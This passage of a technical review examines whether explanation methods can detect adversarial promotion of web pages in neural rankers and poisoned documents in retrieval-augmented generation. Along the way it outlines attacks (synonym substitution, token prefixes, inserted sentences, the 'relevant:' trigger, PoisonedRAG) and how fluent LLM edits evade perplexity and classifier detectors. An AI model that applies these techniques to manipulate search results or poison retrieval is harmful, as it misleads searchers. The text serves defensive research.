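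KernelSHAP may also have done poorly partly because Shapley values define importance differently from the test. In an additive ranker, the exact Shapley value of a feature is $f_j(d_j)$ minus the average output of $f_j$ over the comparison documents. If a feature adds 2.0 points to one document and an average of 1.9 to the comparison documents, its true importance in this test is 2.0 but its Shapley value is 0.1. KernelSHAP could therefore describe the ranker correctly even though its values differ from the test's correct answers.

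The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that established explainers can be close to useless at ordering a simple ranker's features by importance, at least under one reasonable definition of importance. It can't show how often these explainers would find an inserted word.

The new variants label each altered copy by whether it still outranks a chosen document, as top-k binary EXS does. For documents near the top or bottom of the list, almost all the copies can get the same label, which leaves the linear model little to learn from. This finding matters for promoted pages because a successful promotion attack puts a page near the top. Adding more copies with the rarer label helped only slightly, so a tester with access to scores should probably use the scores directly.

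### Planted triggers

Bastings and colleagues got a known answer another way, by training text classifiers to rely on particular tokens. Unlike the additive test, a test with such planted triggers works with words and with models such as BERT.

Gradient length did best on BERT in that test, but the same kind of explainer did worst in the study by Manna and Sett. Both findings can be true, because a gradient without signs may mark the right token while its ranking of the other words hardly changes after an attack. The planted-trigger result is more relevant to recovering adversarial tokens. But recovery isn't guaranteed even when the trigger is known to matter, since one gradient explainer often ranked a planted token far down the list.

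A planted trigger should be easier to find than an ordinary query term. Suppose a trigger adds 4 points to a page's score whatever else the page contains. Deleting it lowers the score by 4, and its Shapley value is also 4, so the trigger will probably rank first among the page's tokens.

Suppose the supplement seller adds a fourth "iron" to a page, and the ranker gives 2.0 points for the first occurrence of the word, 0.8 for the second, 0.4 for the third and 0.2 for the fourth, wherever they appear. Deleting any one of the four lowers the score by 0.2. The Shapley value divides the total of 3.4 equally, giving each occurrence 0.85. Both methods leave the inserted "iron" tied with the three original ones, and both could rank it below many other words. These results are correct, since the ranker treats the four occurrences alike.

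Researchers who plant a trigger during training can confirm that the model relies on it before they test any explainer. An ordinary ranker has not been trained to respond to the seller's "iron", and the word's effect depends on the query and the rest of the page. If a planted trigger appears nowhere in the original data, a rule that marked unfamiliar words would find it without using an explainer or running the model, just as query matching finds many of the words that promotion attacks add.

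Planted-trigger results should therefore apply best to attacks that use the same words for many queries, such as "relevant:" on monoT5 or the recurring tokens in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*. They probably overestimate recovery for added query words and fluent sentences. Planting a trigger in a ranker would still be worthwhile, because an explainer that misses such an easy target is unlikely to find a more ordinary one.

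The four kinds of indirect evidence compare as follows:

| Study | Model | What was known | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu | Neural text rankers | The explanation terms added to a low-ranked document | Rise in rank | MULTIPLEX's terms raised documents most |
| Manna and Sett | BERT and DistilBERT text classifiers | The attack had changed the label | Change in the explanation | LIME, SHAP and the methods multiplied by the input changed most; the plain gradient changed least |
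| *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* | Additive neural ranker with numerical features | What each feature added to the score | Match with the true order of features | The best LIME variant had 20% to 27% more overlap than a random order; LIRME, EXS and KernelSHAP were close to random |
| Bastings and colleagues | Text classifiers trained to rely on planted tokens | Which tokens were planted | Whether explainers ranked them first | Gradient length did best on BERT |

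## Using explanations to flag manipulated documents

Unmanipulated pages also get their scores from query words, so identifying the words that affect a ranker's score most does not by itself identify manipulation. A detector needs a feature that differs between manipulated and unmanipulated pages.

A clean version of the page would help, but a moderator rarely has one. A search engine may keep an older copy, but the seller could have added the words before the search engine's first visit, and honest owners edit their pages too. The size of an edit doesn't reveal much either. In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared MS MARCO documents before and after several attacks. Documents edited by a language model generally stayed close in meaning to the originals, so the researchers expect search engines to have trouble telling such edits from ordinary updates.

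### Signals a detector could take from attributions

An attack that adds a few powerful words might leave a page's score resting on very few tokens. Entropy can measure this concentration. If $p_i$ is token $i$'s share of the positive attribution, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and $2^H$ is the number of tokens that would give the same entropy if they shared the attribution equally. Suppose the inserted "deficiency", "symptoms" and "iron" have attributions of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and each of the page's 95 original tokens has 0.02. Then $2^H$ is about 13, although the page has 100 tokens.

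A hospital page whose score depends just as heavily on three of its own words would also get 13. A page with an inserted 20-token sentence could get about 60 if each token in that sentence had an importance of 0.2 and each of the other 80 tokens had 0.025. A threshold just above 13 would therefore catch the seller's page, but it would also flag the hospital's and miss the inserted sentence. *TextDefense* (Shen et al., 2023) uses the entropy of word importance to detect adversarial text, but the main benchmark for attacks on rankers doesn't include it.

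A detector could also look for important words that don't fit their context, by multiplying each word's attribution by a language model's estimate of how surprising the word is. "Tornadoes" on a page about iron tablets would get a high value if it raised the score. Neither "relevant" nor "iron" would get a high value on the supplement page, because "relevant" is surprising but has no effect on the score, and "iron" affects the score but isn't surprising. A rare technical term such as "ferritin" could also trigger the detector on an honest page, because it is both surprising and important.

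Another possible signal is a large fall in rank when one sentence is removed. CREDENCE, the counterfactual method that removes sentences, already does the necessary calculations. But a short honest page may answer the query in one sentence, and removing that sentence would also cause a large fall. If a synonym attack changes 45 words across a long document, removing any single sentence might not cause a large fall.

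The evidence for the last two signals is mostly indirect. Researchers have tested how well fluency alone, without attributions, identifies attacked documents, and those results provide a baseline for explanation-based detectors.

### Detectors that use no explanation

*Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) built a benchmark from MS MARCO passages and three attacks. PRADA substitutes synonyms, PAT adds a short string of tokens at the start, and IDEM inserts a sentence that connects the passage to the query. The researchers kept only manipulated passages that rose in the ranking, which left about 144,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They paired each one with its original, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

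They tried three detectors that need no examples of attacks. The spamicity detector looks for unusually heavy use of certain terms, the perplexity detector looks for text that a language model finds surprising, and the acceptability detector looks for bad grammar. They also trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar language model, to tell attacked passages from originals. With thresholds or training based on all three attacks, the accuracies were:

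| Detector | *PRADA* | PAT | IDEM | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 59.2% |
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% | 61.4% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% | 73.1% |
| BERT, passage only | 93.1% | 97.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.4% |

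Perplexity does best on synonym substitution, which often produces awkward phrases, but it is hardly better than guessing on IDEM's fluent sentences. Spamicity does best on IDEM, probably because those sentences contain many query words.

The trained classifiers look almost perfect, but only on attacks like those in their training data. When Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa on one attack and tested it on the others, it caught these shares of the attacked passages:

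| Training attack | *PRADA* caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRADA* | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| IDEM | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% |

The classifier seems to have learned the traces of one attack rather than anything common to all manipulation. The acceptability detector works better on new attacks. With a threshold chosen on PAT alone, it caught 85% of PRADA passages and 41% of IDEM passages, but it also wrongly flagged about 23% of the originals.

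### What happens to relevant documents

Chen and colleagues also tested the detectors in a more realistic setting, with up to 1,000 candidate passages per query, at most three of them attacked. They removed every passage a detector flagged, ranked the rest and calculated MRR@10. This measure averages one divided by the position of the first relevant result, counting zero if none is in the top ten.

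| Detector | MRR@10 | Relevant passages discarded per query |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no detector | 0.39 | 0 |
| Attack, no detector | 0.36 | 0 |
| Spamicity | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Perplexity | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 0.34 | 0.13 |

With these thresholds, the three untrained detectors did more damage than the attacks. Loosening the thresholds avoided the damage only because the detectors then flagged almost nothing.

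The last two rows matter most for explanations. Giving RoBERTa the query made it more accurate overall, and it wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the original passages. But those errors fell disproportionately on relevant passages, and it discarded about one for every eight queries. Chen and colleagues think this is because attacked passages are made to look relevant, so a classifier given the query partly learns to recognize relevance.

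A detector based on attributions could easily have the same problem, because attributions for a ranker's score also depend on how the document relates to the query. It could have a low false-alarm rate on randomly chosen documents and still flag many of the best results. Testers should therefore report the false-alarm rate on unmanipulated, highly relevant documents separately.

### Fluent attacks and perplexity

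Perplexity is a weak signal partly because it averages over a whole text. If $p(t_i)$ is the probability that a language model gives to token $i$ after the tokens before it, then

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i)\right)$$

Suppose the 100 tokens of a clean page have an average surprise, $-\ln p(t_i)$, of 3.5, which gives a perplexity of about 33. Adding three tokens with a surprise of 10 each raises the perplexity to only about 40, if the other tokens' values don't change. In the benchmark, the best threshold across all three attacks was 44, so this page would not be flagged. A detector that examined each token separately would be more likely to catch the three added tokens.

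Fluent added text may contain no odd tokens to notice. In *Attack-in-the-Chain*, Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2. The original documents averaged 43.8, those with *PRADA*'s substitutions 102.8, and those with IDEM's sentences 48.5. Documents edited by a large language model averaged 38.3, so they were more fluent than the originals. Their perplexities also overlapped heavily with those of the originals, so any cutoff would have missed many edited documents or flagged many originals.

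Other checks did little better. The edited documents averaged 61 grammar errors, compared with 59 for the originals. Human annotators judged 85% of the edited documents to be untouched, compared with 89% of the originals. A spamicity detector caught between 6% and 38% of the edited documents, depending on the threshold. The published figures don't include how many originals it flagged at the same thresholds, so even the 38% setting may produce too many false positives to be useful.

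The researchers suggest trying detectors of machine-written text. That might catch more of these edits, but many honest site owners also use language models to write or polish their pages.

The best argument for using explanations is that an attack must raise the ranker's score to succeed, even if its wording is natural and does not repeat query words. Removing some combination of words or passages should therefore reveal the attack's effect, even when the document's perplexity is normal. However, a useful paragraph in an honest page also raises the score, and its effect may look the same.

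### TRACE and poisoned answers

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a detector that does use attributions. It works on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers a question using documents that a search system has retrieved. TRACE targets PoisonedRAG, an attack in which someone plants several documents that support the same false answer. For example, an attacker might plant five pages claiming that most iron deficiency comes from drinking too little water.

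TRACE first measures how strongly each token in a retrieved document influences the model's tendency to begin a reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the token's embedding, $x$ is the whole input and $y$ is that opening phrase, the influence is

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\|\nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x)\right\|_2$$

TRACE measures a token's influence by the length of a gradient, as the simplest white-box explainers do. It keeps the five most influential tokens from each document, leaving out punctuation, very common words and words from the question. It then joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and looks for phrases that recur across the documents. In the example, "water" might recur in all five documents.

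TRACE then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of the opening phrase, this time keeping three tokens per document. If the same influential tokens again recur in enough documents, it flags the whole retrieved set without identifying which documents are poisoned.

Chen and colleagues tested TRACE with six language models on three question-answering datasets, retrieving five documents per question. The results depend heavily on how many documents must share a phrase in the first step and a token in the second:

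| Documents required, first and second step | Poisoned sets caught | Clean sets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | Over 90% for nearly all models | Not among the headline results |
| 4 and 3 | 88%, averaged over three models | 13% |
| 4 and 4 | Not among the headline results | 8%, averaged over three models |

The detection rate above 90% and the false-alarm rate below 10% come from different settings, so they don't describe one detector. At the most sensitive setting, TRACE also identified part of the attacker's chosen answer for about 90% of questions on two datasets and over 70% on the third. In a speed test with three models, it took about a second per question with two of them and nine seconds with the other.

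TRACE raised more false alarms when several clean documents supported the same answer. The researchers assembled 17 sets of clean documents in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. With the middle setting and three language models, TRACE flagged 39% of these cases, compared with 13% of ordinary clean sets. The sample is small, but the result makes sense because accurate documents about the same fact also repeat the same answer.

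### What TRACE's results mean for rankers

Adapting the calculation to a ranker only requires replacing $\log P(y \mid x)$ with the ranker's score $f(q,d)$, which gives an ordinary gradient explanation of the score. The rules for choosing suspicious tokens are harder to transfer.

Ignoring words that appear in the question makes sense when the attacker wants to plant an answer, since the answer is usually a different word. But in promotion attacks, the query words themselves often raise the document's score. On the supplement page, this rule would remove "symptoms", "iron" and "deficiency" and leave "relevant" and "fatigue", which had no effect on the score.

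TRACE also needs the same influential words to appear in several documents, but the supplement seller changed only one. Chen and colleagues say they have not validated it against the poisoning of a single document. Checking for recurring words might still help against a campaign that adds the same words to many pages, such as the prompt word "relevant:" or tokens like "tornadoes" that promote documents for many queries. A search company could look for words that are influential on pages about unrelated subjects, since such pages are less likely to share those words for honest reasons.

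Filtering out punctuation carries over to rankers more directly. Without this filter, TRACE flagged 73% of clean sets instead of 13%. A detector for rankers could fail similarly if the gradient explainer gave large values to commas and full stops, so a tester should check this before choosing thresholds.

The same paper mentions RAGMask, which looks for suspicious passages by masking their tokens. It works on individual documents, so it is closer to the task of finding one promoted page, and it resembles checking for a large drop after removing part of the text. A new detector for rankers should be compared with it.

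### Making the promotion fail

A search company can also change the ranker so that attacks have less effect, without flagging pages or showing explanations. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call a ranker robust if the quality of its top results differs by no more than a small tolerance between ordinary test data and attacked data.

*RobustMask* does this by randomly masking words in a document, scoring many masked copies and averaging the scores. Let $k$ be the number of words left visible in a document of $T$ words, and $R$ the number of words the attacker changed. The probability that a copy still shows at least one changed word is

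$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{T-R}{k}}{\binom{T}{k}}$$

For a 100-word page with five added words, masking 60% of the words gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.93, so most copies still contain at least one added word, but few contain all five. The added words "iron" and "deficiency" are both visible in only about 16% of copies. If masking other words makes no difference, the half point they add as a pair shrinks to about 0.08 in the average. An unmanipulated page that makes its point in several places would probably lose less of its score. With 90% masking, $\Delta$ falls to about 0.42, but the ranker has only ten words of each copy to work with.

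In tests on TREC DL 2019 queries with a BERT ranker, the attacks succeeded this often, judged by the top ten results:

| Masking | Keyword stuffing | PAT | *PRADA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT ranker | 92.9% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| 30% | 64.3% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

The published caption labels these figures defense success rates, but they only make sense as attack success rates, which is how the accompanying discussion describes them. On ordinary MS MARCO queries, 60% masking lowered MRR@10 only from 34.3 to 34.1 on a 100-point scale. Averaging 50, 100 or 200 copies made little difference, but even 50 copies require running the ranker 50 times as often.

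*RobustMask* also claims a mathematical guarantee that would certify more than 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to as much as 30% of a document's words. The printed proof appears to contain an error. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the average score can rise by at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is the average score of the copies that still show a changed word. The published bound also multiplies this by $1/\binom{T}{k}$, which is less than $10^{-28}$ for a 100-word page with 60% masking.

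The smaller bound can't be right. If a ranker gives 1 to any text containing one of the attacker's five words and 0 to everything else, the attack raises its average score from 0 to 0.93, which is more than that bound allows. The extra factor may be only a slip in the write-up, but the certified percentages need checking against the correct formula. The measured attack results don't depend on the formula.

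A company that used masking in this way could produce an explanation with little extra computation. LIME also masks words and records the resulting scores, so the company could fit a linear model to the copies it had already scored. However, the explanation would describe how the ranker responds to heavily masked text, and not necessarily how it responds to the whole page.

### Correcting vulnerable neurons

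Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Hardening Everything*, change the ranker's internal parameters instead. They make an attacked version of each document in 500 query-document pairs. For every neuron in certain layers, they measure how much the attack changes its activation and multiply that by how strongly the neuron affects the ranking loss. This is a kind of attribution to neurons instead of words.

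The method then chooses 128 neurons, favoring those that are most affected and whose patterns of failure differ, because many of the most affected neurons may fail on the same documents. Finally, it slightly adjusts their parameters so that they respond to an attacked document more as they do to the clean one.

They tested this with one attack that uses gradients and another that uses a large language model to write sentences. They used one to find the neurons, then tested the corrected ranker on both. For a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, these shares of attacked documents still rose:

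| Attack used to find the neurons | Before, seen attack | After, seen attack | Before, unseen attack | After, unseen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 95.3% | 39.2% | 98.5% | 47.6% |
| Written by a language model | 97.4% | 41.8% | 96.4% | 45.5% |

The correction worked much better on the unseen attack than the trained classifiers in the detection benchmark did, though the two sets of figures measure different things. MRR@10 on clean data hardly changed, from 38.3 to 38.8 in the first case and to 38.2 in the second. Switching the chosen neurons off instead of correcting them lowered MRR@10 to 37.2, which suggests that these neurons also help with ordinary ranking.

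More than 40% of unseen attacks still succeeded, so a search company would need other protection too. The method also requires examples of attacks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of neurons may be biased towards those examples. They add that correcting one set of neurons might create new weak points.

### How many flags would be right

Even a detector with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if manipulated documents are rare. Suppose a collection has 100,000 documents, of which 100 are manipulated. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

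| | Documents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags (1.8%) are correct. At two minutes per flagged document, a reviewer would need about 170 hours to check them all.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of documents that are manipulated, $t$ the detection rate and $u$ the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

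$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)u}$$

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct. Catching more of the manipulated documents would barely help, because even a detector that found all 100 would be right in only 2% of its flags at a 5% false-alarm rate.

The detection benchmark has the same problem. Among 1,000 candidates with three attacked passages, RoBERTa without the query would flag about 16 clean passages and three attacked ones, so around 15% of its flags would be right despite its 98.4% accuracy. TRACE would do worse at its middle setting, with fewer than 1% of its alarms correct if one question in 1,000 had poisoned results. TRACE's designers recognize this problem and recommend it for initial screening, with further checks before anyone acts on an alarm.

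Flagging only documents that trigger both signals would reduce false alarms, but probably by less than if the signals were independent. Two independent detectors that each flagged 5% of honest documents would both flag only 0.25% of them. But an honest page that answers a query briefly is likely to trigger both signals, with an explanation concentrated on a few tokens and a large fall when one sentence is removed.

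A much larger share of the detector's flags would be right if it examined only documents already under suspicion. Suppose complaints, links to known spam sites or sudden climbs in the ranking narrow the collection to 1,000 documents, including all 100 manipulated ones. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 90 manipulated and 45 unmanipulated documents, so two thirds of its flags would be right. The false-alarm rate may be higher in this group, however, since many of the unmanipulated documents would be highly relevant pages. If it were 13% instead of 5%, only 43% of the flags would be right.

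### Helping a reviewer inspect a suspicious page

An explanation is most useful at this later stage, when a person has a reason to examine a particular page. A typical MS MARCO document has more than 1,000 words, and an attack may have added only one sentence. An explanation can suggest which sentence to check first, and the reviewer can delete it and run the ranker again to see whether the page's rank drops. The reviewer still has to judge whether the sentence is useful to readers, since useful text can also raise a page's rank.

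Explanations can also help after a reviewer has confirmed an attack. If they mark the same unusual word as important on 50 confirmed pages, engineers can search for other pages that contain it or write a rule against it. They can also use the confirmed pages as examples for correcting the ranker.

However, highlighting words could make reviewers less accurate. The annotators who judged EMPRA's inserted sentences suspected half of the clean passages, and highlights could make clean sentences look even more suspicious. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of attacked and clean pages, some without highlights, some with the explainer's highlights and some with highlights on random sentences. The explainer's highlights would be worth using if they helped reviewers catch more attacked pages without flagging more clean ones.
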